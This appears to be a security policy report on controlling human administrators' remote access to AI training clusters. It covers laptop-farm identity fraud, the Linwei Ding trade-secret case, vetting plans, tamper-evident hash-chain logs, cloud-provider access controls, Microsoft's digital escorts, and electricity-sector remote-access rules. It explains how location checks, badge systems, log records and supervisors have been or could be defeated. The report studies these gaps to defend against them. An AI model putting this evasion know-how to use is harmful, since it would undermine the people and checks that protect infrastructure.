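The company counts may overlap, so adding them could count some victims twice. Knoot's case shows how cheaply a helper can defeat a location check. He received $15,100, about 6% of the salaries that passed through his laptop farm. His victims then spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages.

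The Wang case is the closest to AI infrastructure. The US Department of Justice says the conspirators used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, and that helpers hosted hundreds of company computers in their homes. Between January and April 2024, a conspirator overseas accessed files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included information marked as controlled under the US arms-export regulations (ITAR), even though the company had a legal duty to control foreign access to it.

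Enforcement has not ended North Korea's use of laptop farms in the US. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) describes an Ohio indictment alleging a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025, had more than 70 victim companies and earned about $3 million. In a separate operation in September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that the workers used virtual private networks as well as American helpers.

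The FBI also says that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews and verify false identities. The person an employer interviews by video may therefore not be the person who later signs in. An in-person meeting where the employer hands over the laptop and security key would be harder to fake, but the new administrator could still pass the equipment to someone else afterwards.

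These cases can't show how often employers' checks succeed, because rejected applicants are rarely prosecuted. The department's accounts of the Wang, Knoot and Prince cases mention no access to training clusters or model weights. Most of the workers seem to have wanted wages, although some stole data and tried to extort its owners. The workers kept their access long enough to worry an AI developer. Knoot's farm ran for about a year and the Wangs' scheme for about three, which is ample time for a worker with administrative access to do serious harm.

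### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose theft of trade secrets was mentioned earlier, used his own name, so an identity check would have found nothing false. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software that runs AI jobs in its data centres, and he had permission to see confidential information about those centres.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's checks in unusual detail. Employees scanned badges to enter buildings, and guards and cameras monitored the sites. Google identified each device before letting it join the network and required two-factor sign-in for work accounts. It collected badge scans, network addresses and sign-in records in one database. If an employee's badge was scanned in one place while their account connected from another, the system produced an "Impossible Location Signal" and alerted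 the security team. Google also told employees to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited network access for those travelling to certain countries, including China.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the trade secrets at more than 2,000 pages. They covered the design of Google's AI chips and systems, a custom network card, and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. This information would help someone build or attack a training cluster.

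During the same period, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he later founded another, without telling Google about either. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported the jury's verdict, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

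The scans would mislead anyone who checked only attendance, because a badge reader proves only that a badge was there, but a login from a Chinese address on the same days should have triggered Google's signal. According to the indictment, other evidence exposed him. Google noticed new uploads on about 2 December and questioned him on the 8th, when he signed a statement that he had deleted any company information. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing investor conference as head of his own company. It then suspended his access, found the earlier uploads in its records, and saw camera footage of the colleague with his badge.

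Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after it began, using records it already had. The location check had limited relevance, because an authorised employee can copy files from his usual desk. Information about Ding's outside business would have been more useful, but it might have come late, since the first job email cited in the indictment arrived about three weeks after the first upload.

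In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions still stand.

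On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

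### Vetting and technology control plans

A technology control plan sets out in writing who may use controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades to employ foreign nationals without illegally releasing technology to them. An organisation first identifies the controlled material and the jobs that need it. It then decides who may do those jobs, whether any of them needs an export licence, and how to keep everyone else out. For example, a foreign engineer might maintain a cluster's cooling software but have no access to storage that holds the results of weapons-related tests.

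Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI developers adopt these plans. The US Commerce Department looks for six elements in them: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The information security element needs to change for AI, because a conventional plan records who opened a controlled file, but a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file. The article therefore proposes that developers log what employees ask internal models and what the models return.

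Under the proposal, vetting becomes stricter as access becomes more dangerous. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists of restricted people. Staff who query unreleased models or test them for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risks would also face a review of "substantive contacts", a term from the arms-export regulations that covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest vetting, modelled on the government's guidelines for security clearances. They would complete a detailed questionnaire and be vetted continuously, which might catch a second job that began after hiring.

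One argument against simply excluding foreigners is that developers would lose talent. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, and a finding that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. If developers cannot employ these people, some will work for foreign competitors, and China is actively recruiting. In June 2026, a federal directive led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign employees from two models for about two weeks.

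The other argument is that nationality alone predicts little about an individual. A review of contacts and conduct considers facts closer to the risk, such as undisclosed work for a foreign company. It is meant to find evidence like Ding's months in China and his meetings with investors there. However, such a review depends on disclosure or investigation, and Ding disclosed nothing. Just Security cites long practice in other industries as support but gives no figures for how many thefts these reviews prevent.

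State law can also make vetting harder. California requires employers that commission certain outside investigations to disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get written permission and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could hold the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a few sensitive jobs. Either approach would make it harder for employees to challenge a mistake, and a researcher with family in China could lose a job without learning why.

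Vetting can't remove the need for a licence. Existing exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The arms-export regulations are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Because a developer cannot always predict which regulations will apply to a model's next answer, Just Security accepts that the developer may have to exclude some employees from weapons-related tests altogether, but argues that they could keep access to the models for other work.

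The proposal focuses on foreign employees, so it could miss people like those in the court cases. A North Korean using a stolen American identity would appear in the personnel file as a citizen and could escape the extra review. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, and US export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, even if they keep their original citizenship. To catch both kinds of case, a developer would have to verify identity in person and review outside ties for everyone who can reach the weights, including American citizens.

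## Can logs and supervisors catch a misused session?

An administrator can pass every identity check and still misuse a session, as Ding did. An organisation can catch this by logging what administrators do and reviewing the logs afterwards, or by having a supervisor watch while they work. Logging is cheaper, but the organisation often discovers a theft only after the data has gone.

### What a useful record holds

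The engineer in the earlier example signs in at night to install a driver on a storage server that holds checkpoints. A log entry that reads "admin logged in, 02:10" would hardly help an investigator, because several people may share the "admin" account and the entry doesn't show what any of them did. A useful record covers five points.

| Point | What to record | What an investigator can check |
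|---|---|---|
| Who | The named person or AI agent, and the security key or credential | Whether that person was on duty |
| From where | Device, network address and country | Whether the place agrees with badge scans and travel records |
| Under which approval | Request number, approver, permitted task and expiry time | Whether the session went beyond the task |
| Which commands | Full text, the contents of any script, and the result | Whether the work matched the stated reason |
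| Which data left | Files, amount and destination | Whether someone copied the weights |

Approval records and command logs are more useful together than separately. If the approval covers only work on a driver but the commands include reading a checkpoint, software can flag the mismatch without anyone reading the whole session.

A script is a file of commands that runs as a single command, and its author can give it any name. A log that records only the name shows very little, so the system should also save the script's contents.

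Someone still has to review the session logs. Google had records of Ding's uploads but took about 19 months to find the main theft. Detailed logs are also worth stealing, because commands sometimes contain passwords and a year of commands would show an intruder how the cluster works, so the organisation has to limit who can read the logs.

### Keeping the record out of the administrator's hands

An administrator with full rights on a server can usually switch off its logging, edit the log file or delete it. The server should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate log system that lets it add entries but not change them. STIG Viewer (2024), which reproduces US Defense Department security rules, lists a requirement for rented cloud infrastructure to collect log records centrally, and the accompanying explanation mentions backing up audit records to a system other than the one being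 audited.

A jump host can record a command before it reaches the server, but management controllers that administrators reach by another route have to send their own entries to the log system. The people who run the log system should have no rights on the cluster. The log system and the cluster should also use separate identity systems, because anyone who controlled a shared one could misuse the cluster and then erase the evidence.

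An administrator can also cut the server's connection to the log system. If every server sends a short message each minute, the security team can investigate when one is missing. But hardware fails daily in a large cluster, so many missing messages will have innocent causes, and a team that sees too many may start to ignore them.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Separation leaves one person who can still change the record, the log system's own administrator. A tamper-evident log makes such a change detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

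hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and || joins two pieces end to end. The chain begins from an agreed value, h₀.

In a toy version, each entry is a three-digit number giving the gigabytes that a command sent out of the cluster. Each hash is the remainder when the previous hash, joined to the new entry, is divided by 997, and h₀ is 000. The first command sends 2 gigabytes, so joining 000 and 002 gives 000002, and the remainder is 2. The second sends 900, so joining 002 and 900 gives 002900, and the remainder is 906.

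| Entry | True gigabytes | True hash | Altered gigabytes | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 002 | 002 | 002 | 002 |
| 2 | 900 | 906 | 003 | 009 |
| 3 | 005 | 729 | 005 | 032 |
| 4 | 001 | 194 | 001 | 097 |

An administrator who wants to hide the large transfer changes the second entry from 900 to 3. If the old hashes stay in place, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 009 for that entry but finds 906 in the log, and so knows that something is wrong.

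A more careful administrator also recalculates every hash from the second entry on. The log now contains 002, 009, 032 and 097, and each hash is correct for the entry beside it. An auditor who has only this log will find nothing wrong, but one who received the hash 194 when the session ended will see that it doesn't match the log's final hash, 097.

This is why someone outside the administrator's control, such as another team, an outside auditor or a customer, must keep the latest hash. A real hash is only a few dozen characters long and reveals practically nothing about the entries, so a developer can share it without disclosing the log. The developer also has to share hashes often, because if it shares one every hour, an administrator can rewrite anything added since the last one.

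The toy function would be useless in practice because many different numbers leave the same remainder. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Even a sound chain shows only that someone changed the log, and recovering the original entries requires a second copy. The chain also can't reveal an entry that was false when the system wrote it, or a command that never reached the log.

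### Records of the cloud provider's own access

When a developer rents its cluster, the provider logs its own engineers' access, and the developer does not control those logs. Google and Microsoft let customers see some of this access and, in some cases, refuse it.

Google's Access Transparency service gives a customer a log of what Google's staff do when they access the customer's data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*, each entry includes the action, the time, the reason, and the staff member's physical location, employer and job category. Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* lists the country of the person's permanent desk separately from their physical location, so an engineer working outside that country should stand out. A companion service, Access Approval, requires Google's staff to ask the customer for approval before they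 access the data. The log entry can then include the approval's number, so the customer can match the two.

Some access by a cloud provider does not appear in the customer's logs. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases in which the law forbids Google to tell the customer, so an empty log does not prove that nobody looked at the data. It also lists access by Google's standard automated systems, on the grounds that their code has passed a security and privacy review by several people. The customer has to trust that review, and this exclusion will matter more if Google automates more maintenance.

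Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers of Azure, its cloud, decide whether a support engineer may access their data. An engineer who cannot fix a fault with ordinary tools requests temporary rights, sometimes with a manager's approval. If the work requires customer data, the customer receives an email and can check the original support ticket before deciding. Microsoft lists storage, virtual machines and managed Kubernetes among the services Lockbox covers, which would include much of a rented training cluster. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) puts the total at 42 services. It also describes a new role that should let customers approve requests about their identity system without using a Global Administrator, their most powerful type of account.

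A separate version of Lockbox covers Microsoft 365, the company's email and document services. Training clusters don't run there, but a developer's staff may well use these services to discuss passwords and security plans. Microsoft limits each approval to four hours and restricts the engineer to pre-approved commands.

| Service and date of terms | Consent | What the log shows | Main exceptions |
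|---|---|---|---|
| Google Access Transparency, 2026 | None, unless the customer adds Access Approval | Each action, with the staff member's location, employer and job category | Secret legal orders; automated systems |
| Azure Customer Lockbox, June 2025 | Customer; a request expires after four days | The request and the decision | Emergencies; accidental exposure; legal demands |
| Microsoft 365 Customer Lockbox, May 2026 | Customer; a request expires after 12 hours | The decision and each action, under the name "Microsoft Operator" | Legal demands |

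A Microsoft 365 customer who sees the label "Microsoft Operator" can tell what happened and from which network address, but not which engineer did it. Azure's exception for emergencies is more worrying for a developer. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, also notes that Microsoft can bypass Lockbox for emergency or legal reasons. Microsoft says such events are rare and mostly do not require customer data. But an attacker inside Microsoft who could cause an outage might then reach a customer's data without triggering a Lockbox request, and the customer would depend on Microsoft's review afterwards.

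Microsoft has proposed a further arrangement for Europe, called Data Guardian. In *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*, from June 2025, it promised that only staff living in Europe would control remote access to its European systems. Microsoft says that when an engineer elsewhere needs access, staff in Europe will approve the session and monitor it in real time, and a tamper-evident log will record it. In May 2026, Microsoft's website still marked the service "Coming soon".

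Data Guardian would require the supervisor to live in Europe, but the supervisor would still work for an American company. Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services* raises this objection and names the CLOUD Act among the US laws that would continue to apply. The arrangement also depends on whether the supervisor can understand what a distant engineer is doing, which has already been a problem for Microsoft in the United States.

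### The digital escorts

For nearly a decade, engineers in China helped maintain US Defense Department systems in Microsoft's cloud under the supervision of Americans known as "digital escorts". The investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft relied on engineers in China, India, Europe and elsewhere. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that the officials had raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. He said the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that escorts became "the path of least resistance". Microsoft introduced them around 2016. A typical session had four steps:

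1. An engineer in China opened a ticket to take on a repair.
2. An escort in the United States, who held a security clearance, picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's system.

The engineers never signed in themselves, so Microsoft could say that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Any check on the account would have shown a cleared American at an American address, even though someone in China had written the commands. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive data, including material that directly supports military operations.

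Most escorts could not judge what they were pasting. ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* reports that Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied escorts, advertised for one in January 2025 at $18 to $28 an hour. The advertisement listed most technical skills as "nice to have" and made a security clearance the main requirement. Many escorts were former military personnel with little programming experience. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a malicious script were called "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". The work varied so widely, from firewall changes to software updates, that one escort thought no training could cover it.

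The number of sessions does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Even 1,000 a month would average only 20 per escort, although the escorts may also have supervised engineers in other countries.

Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped to develop the escort system, said that training, audit logs and other controls made the remaining risk minimal. Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and described the escort's role as providing "a recording and a witness". Microsoft said it also reviewed code automatically and used an internal process called "Lockbox" to check whether requests were safe. These controls could have caught some attacks that an escort missed. One working escort expected the security team to find a malicious update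 eventually, but had "no idea" whether they would find it before it caused damage.

Several people had warned Microsoft. A former employee who worked on its security strategy opposed the idea before it began, and a project manager at Lockheed Martin, which hired the first escorts, doubted that the pay would attract the right people. In 2024, a former Insight Global contractor complained to the Defense Department. The inspector general of the department's IT agency closed the case in August and passed the information to agency management. When ProPublica asked about escorts a year later, the agency's spokesperson could not at first find anyone who had heard of them.

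Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company had submitted on 28 February 2025. The 125-page plan covered escorted access in a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through, where Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel". Microsoft did not mention that these personnel included foreigners abroad, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. It also did not mention its operations in China.

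The Defense Department's IT agency reviewed and accepted the plan. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its compliance, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft paid Kratos, as the federal system requires. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos "vehemently" denied. Even an honest assessor might have passed the plan, because Kratos described its job as determining whether a company had documented its controls accurately, and the paragraphs on escorts were accurate but incomplete.

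Within days of the first report, Microsoft announced that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, as ProPublica reported. Microsoft then promised similar steps for other government customers, after ProPublica found the same arrangement at parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. It did not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace those in China. Amazon and Oracle said they did not use staff in China for federal customers, and Google said it had no escort programme.

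In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, a new outside audit and an investigation of the engineers in China. According to ProPublica, the investigation was to consider whether the engineers had hidden anything in the code. The Defense Department gave no update when ProPublica asked in December, so it is still unclear whether anyone misused the access.

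The Pentagon changed its rules in September 2025. As ProPublica describes the new rules, cloud providers may use only staff from "non-adversarial countries", and an escort must be technically qualified in the system or code concerned. Providers must also keep detailed audit logs that identify both the escort and the person escorted, with their countries of origin, and record the commands they executed and the settings they changed. This corrects a serious weakness, because a log that named only the account holder would attribute the engineer's work to the escort. The published description does not mention any requirement to log data leaving the system, which an investigator would also want.

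ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that Congress put the ban on staff in China and other adversarial countries into law that December. The Pentagon has since gone further, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells compliance services. On the company's reading, the version of the rules dated 30 June 2026 allows escorts for people who physically enter a site, such as cleaners and delivery workers, but requires anyone who runs commands or provides technical support to meet the personnel requirements themselves. If that reading is right, the Pentagon has largely stopped accepting escorts as a substitute for vetting engineers.

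### What live supervision needs

An escort has to understand the work they supervise. NIST guidance had already called for "technically qualified" escorts for repairs inside restricted government offices. But someone who can judge a repair to Azure's underlying software can probably do the repair, so hiring such people is expensive and removes much of the saving that attracted Microsoft to escorts. An organisation can reduce the skill escorts need by limiting a session to a short list of approved commands, although an unusual fault may need a command that is not on the list.

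A competent supervisor also needs time to read. If a careful reviewer can check 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line script takes five hours to review, but a supervisor who first sees it on a video call has only a few minutes. Engineers should therefore submit long scripts in advance, and the system can compare hashes to confirm that it runs the script the supervisor read. An urgent repair may not leave time for this, which is a reason to prepare and review scripts for common faults beforehand.

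The supervisor must also be able to stop the session before the harm is done. Copying out the 1-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, so someone watching might have time to cut the connection. Deleting the checkpoints or copying an encryption key could take seconds, so the system should hold commands like these until the supervisor approves them. The digital escorts could already block commands, because nothing ran until they pasted it, but they rarely knew enough to tell which ones to block.

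Stopping a session also takes some courage. A contractor on $18 an hour who halts a repair during an outage may be wrong, and the customer will notice the delay, so the contractor needs an employer who will accept some false alarms. One escort repeatedly raised the skills gap with Microsoft over several years and received thanks, but it is unclear whether the company acted on the warnings. An organisation can test its own supervisors by having a trusted engineer slip harmless but forbidden commands into ordinary sessions and counting how many the supervisors stop.

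## What do electricity, telecoms and nuclear rules require of remote access?

Electricity, telecoms and nuclear regulators already legally require many of these controls. They disagree most about whether an administrator's location matters. The Australian state of New South Wales normally forbids anyone abroad from operating its electricity networks, whereas North American electricity regulators accept a connection from any country if it passes through the required equipment.

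### The network licences of New South Wales

Five companies hold licences to run electricity networks in the state. Transgrid and ACEREZ carry power at high voltage, while Ausgrid, Endeavour Energy and Essential Energy distribute it to homes and businesses. State law requires the energy minister to impose conditions that keep a "substantial operational presence in Australia". The Independent Pricing and Regulatory Tribunal (IPART), the state regulator, enforces the conditions.

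IPART's *Review of electricity network operators' critical infrastructure licence conditions* (2025) traces the conditions to December 2015, when the government added them to Transgrid's licence after leasing out its network. Ausgrid and Endeavour Energy received them after similar leases in 2016 and 2017. Essential Energy, which the state still owns, received them in 2019. It had a five-year plan to comply, which suggests that moving control and data onshore took a lot of work.

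IPART recommended a clearer text in May 2025, and the minister adopted it within weeks. The conditions on remote access are in Appendix B of each licence. IPART's *Draft instrument of variation of conditions of distributor's licence* contains the version recommended for Ausgrid. IPART's *Essential Energy licence conditions* (2025) has the same Appendix B, in force from 1 July 2025. IPART's *Instrument of variation of Transgrid licence conditions* (2025) and, for ACEREZ, its *Instrument of variation of conditions of transmission operator's licence* (2025) took effect on the same day. Ausgrid's latest licence, IPART's *Instrument of variation of conditions of distributor's licence* (2026), keeps the same conditions and dates Ausgrid's 2025 change to 16 June.

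### Control only from within Australia

Condition B.2.3 is the most important one for remote administrators. It requires that the network can be accessed, operated and controlled only from within Australia, and that it has no connection that could enable a person abroad to operate any part of it. Transgrid told IPART that the second requirement was duplicative, but IPART kept it as additional protection. An operator that blocks foreign logins to its control room might still have a supplier's support link or a connection to a parent company's network, and the second requirement covers those connections too.

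The first part covers only the computers and software that directly support operational technology, meaning the systems that monitor or control equipment such as switches. Essential Energy asked for this clarification because the old wording could have included almost any office computer. The first part therefore does not cover staff email, but a link between the email network and the control room would have to satisfy the second part.

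Operators must use "best industry practice" to do all this, but the licence does not define the phrase. Anchoram Consulting asked IPART to name relevant standards. IPART refused because operators already comply in different ways and because it wants the condition to keep up with technology. The lack of named standards gives operators useful freedom, but each auditor has to decide whether a particular firewall or jump host is good enough.

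The condition restricts where people may operate the network from, regardless of their nationality. An Australian engineer on holiday in Bali may not operate it, but a foreign citizen in Sydney may. The licence also leaves the operator to decide how to verify people's locations. A laptop farm in Sydney could therefore defeat the condition, as Knoot's laptop farm in Nashville defeated his victims' checks.

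Microsoft's digital escorts would be hard to classify under this wording. If an engineer abroad sent commands for a colleague in Sydney to paste, the operator could argue that the colleague was operating the network from within Australia. IPART could reply that the engineer who wrote the commands was controlling it. IPART's argument seems closer to the condition's purpose, but the text does not mention supervised sessions.

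The rule for maintenance is less strict. Condition B.2.1 requires an operator to take "all practical and reasonable steps" to maintain the network solely from within Australia. Condition B.2.2 lets it buy components abroad or send them there for physical servicing if buying or servicing them in Australia is not reasonably practicable. The responsible senior officers must approve the specific person or company. A component is any part of the network with a processor, data storage or a communications link.

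If a protective relay, a device that disconnects a faulty power line, stops working and only its German manufacturer can repair it, the operator can remove it and ship it to Germany with the officers' approval. But an engineer in Germany cannot log in to the relay while it is connected to the network unless the operator has an exemption. IPART also rejected a proposal to allow remote servicing through a separate test environment. The repaired relay could come back with malicious firmware, so the officers' approval is useful only if the operator also inspects it on return.

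The previous licences required a senior officer to approve all maintenance by outside companies, including Australian ones. IPART dropped this requirement because it could delay necessary repairs.

Condition B.2.4 requires an operator to notify the federal government before it takes steps to outsource any part of the network's operation or control. The notice goes to the "Commonwealth Representative", a role filled by the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) in the Department of Home Affairs. The duty applies even if the contractor is Australian. The condition gives the CISC no veto and sets no minimum notice period, but early notice allows officials to raise concerns before the operator has chosen a supplier. The ban in B.2.3 would still apply to a contractor who wanted to work from abroad.

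### Data, directors and senior officers

An intruder with a control system's designs and operating manuals can look for weaknesses without connecting to the system. Condition B.3.1 therefore limits where operators keep sensitive data and who can read it.

| Data | Must stay in Australia | Access only from Australia | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs, manuals and other information about operational technology | Yes | Yes | The operator's own people and approved contractors, if the operator has authorised them |
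| Electricity use at an identifiable site in the past 30 days ("load data") | Yes | No | The operator, approved contractors and anyone else it authorises |
| Other people's communications and security camera footage that pass through its systems | Yes | Yes | The operator, approved contractors and anyone else it authorises |

IPART's draft also allowed only people in Australia to access load data. Endeavour Energy objected that several of its critical applications relied on overseas support, and IPART removed the restriction because the previous licence had not contained it. The storage rule is weak without an access rule, because the operator must keep load data in Australia but an authorised person abroad can read it and may be able to copy it.

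Condition B.3.2 contains exceptions for legal duties, professional advisers, other companies in the electricity sector and prospective buyers of the business. Some are quite broad. A service provider may receive protected data if it needs the data for its work, the disclosure is in the ordinary course of business, and it follows best industry practice. The German manufacturer in the relay example might receive a technical manual this way, although its engineer still couldn't log in. The exception for prospective buyers does not exclude foreign ones.

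The licence also requires at least two directors to be Australian citizens who live in Australia. The senior officers responsible for network operations, operational technology and security must live in Australia but need not be citizens. All of these people must have either a Negative Vetting Level 1 government security clearance or a background check done after 1 January 2025 and within the past ten years.

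IPART's decision to accept background checks as an alternative to clearances divided the industry. Clearances can take months, and operators had complained about delays. CyberCX, a security consultancy that advised IPART, thought the check alone was sufficient. Ausgrid opposed giving companies the choice because cleared staff can receive confidential warnings from federal agencies. Essential Energy welcomed the choice but said it would keep obtaining clearances so that its staff could receive those warnings. The CISC supported the check because it is quicker and more accessible, but acknowledged that it is less robust.

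If a company relies on a background check, condition B.2.9 requires it to ensure, based on the result, that the person does not present a security risk. Ausgrid said it could not ensure this for directors because its shareholders appoint them. IPART kept the condition and noted that Ausgrid could obtain clearances for its directors instead. If a director or officer leaves, the company has two months to meet the citizenship and residence requirements again and eight months to meet the clearance or check requirement. IPART can approve longer periods.

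These conditions require vetting for people at the top of the company, but most administrators are below that level. The federal Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers more of them. It lets a company give a "critical worker" access to critical components only after assessing that the person is suitable. Ten years between checks is also a long time for someone whose finances or loyalties might change, and continuous vetting is meant to address that weakness.

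### The yearly audit

By 30 September each year, every operator must report on its compliance during the financial year to 30 June. An independent auditor examines the report, and the board passes a resolution certifying whether the company complied. IPART's *Electricity networks reporting manual* (2025) requires operators to describe each breach, including its risks, causes, remedy and expected date of full compliance. The chair or another authorised director signs, which makes it harder for the board to claim later that it was unaware of a breach.

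The operator arranges the audit, but IPART decides who is qualified to do it. IPART's *Critical infrastructure licence conditions audits* (2025) calls for auditors who are independent of the operator. IPART also considers their experience with security standards and electrical systems. A security clearance is desirable but not essential. The auditor has to test evidence against the licence conditions for the whole year. This task is broader than the one Kratos described in Microsoft's case, and it would give an auditor reason to ask where the escorted engineers were located.

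Under a yearly audit, if an operator opened a forbidden foreign connection in early July 2025, the report covering it would not be due until the end of September 2026, almost 15 months later. The auditor might also struggle to work out who used the connection, because Appendix B does not require operators to record individual sessions. The quality of the evidence depends on what the operator chose to log or what other rules required it to log.

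### What a Protocol can change

A Protocol is a written agreement between an operator and the CISC that can replace some of the licence conditions. An operator that wants one must go through a formal risk assessment, describe the exception it needs and show that it would have suitable controls. The licence lists what a Protocol may contain:

- when the operator may buy or maintain components offshore;
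- the method and activities for repairs that involve remote access from offshore;
- when the operator may hold sensitive data offshore, and who may access it;
- the exceptional circumstances in which the Protocol applies;
- which licence conditions it displaces, and what applies in their place;
- the activities and processes that provide enough cybersecurity.

As a hypothetical example, a Protocol could let two named engineers at a foreign supplier connect through a jump host in Sydney for four hours, while a qualified Australian engineer watches and a separate system records every command. The licence requires none of these safeguards. It also sets no maximum duration for a Protocol and no test that the CISC must apply before agreeing to one.

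A Protocol can displace only four conditions: onshore maintenance (B.2.1), onshore operation and control (B.2.3), notice of outsourcing (B.2.4) and onshore data (B.3.1). It can't remove the requirements for directors and senior officers or excuse an operator from the yearly report, audit and certification. So even an operator with broad permission for offshore access would still have vetted managers in Australia and an auditor checking its compliance with the Protocol.

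Under condition B.1.2, the exemption applies only while the operator complies with the Protocol's terms. If the Protocol allowed a four-hour session and the operator let it run for six, the operator could breach the original ban as well as the Protocol. Operators therefore have a strong reason to design sessions that close automatically.

The federal CISC assesses the risk and agrees to the terms of each Protocol, while the state regulator, IPART, enforces the licence. Since 2025, the operator has had to give IPART a copy of the Protocol within 14 days so that IPART knows which conditions apply to each company. IPART could previously approve some data arrangements itself, and those approvals remain valid, so an auditor may have to check a licence, a Protocol and an older agreement together. No condition requires a company to publish its Protocol, so outsiders cannot tell how much offshore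 access the exemptions allow, although publishing the details could help an attacker.

Operators value the exemptions because the bans are costly. Transgrid told IPART that allowing access to critical data only from Australia made its purchasing less efficient. IPART did no detailed cost-benefit analysis, but argued that a widespread attack would cost far more than regulation and that the operators had already paid most of the cost of setting up compliant systems. The first argument is plausible, but it depends on how much the conditions reduce the chance of an attack. CyberCX and the CISC consider the licence a higher security standard than the federal Act, which requires operators to reduce material risks from remote access as far as reasonably practicable.

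### North America's rules for remote sessions

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards sort control systems by how much damage their loss or misuse could do. Large control centres are high-impact, a power plant of at least 1,500 megawatts is usually medium-impact, and most smaller sites are low-impact.

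The standard CIP-005-7, in force since October 2022, governs remote access to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. A remote session has to meet three requirements:

1. The engineer's computer connects to an "Intermediate System", NERC's term for a jump host, and never directly to the protected system.
2. Encryption protects the connection as far as the Intermediate System and ends there, so that the utility can inspect the traffic before it goes further.
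3. The engineer signs in with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a security key.

"Remote" in this standard means outside the utility's protected network, so even an engineer in the next room may need to use the Intermediate System. The standard doesn't restrict which country someone connects from. NERC's remote-access rules would allow an authorised supplier in Shanghai to administer a control centre in Ohio, although sanctions or the utility's own policy might prevent it.

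Utilities must follow additional rules for vendors, the outside companies that supply or maintain equipment. A utility must have a way to identify vendors' active remote sessions and a way to disable them, whether a person signed in or a machine connected automatically. For systems that control electronic or physical access, the utility must also be able to stop a disconnected vendor from reconnecting. Otherwise, a vendor's compromised software could restore the connection a second after the utility closed it.

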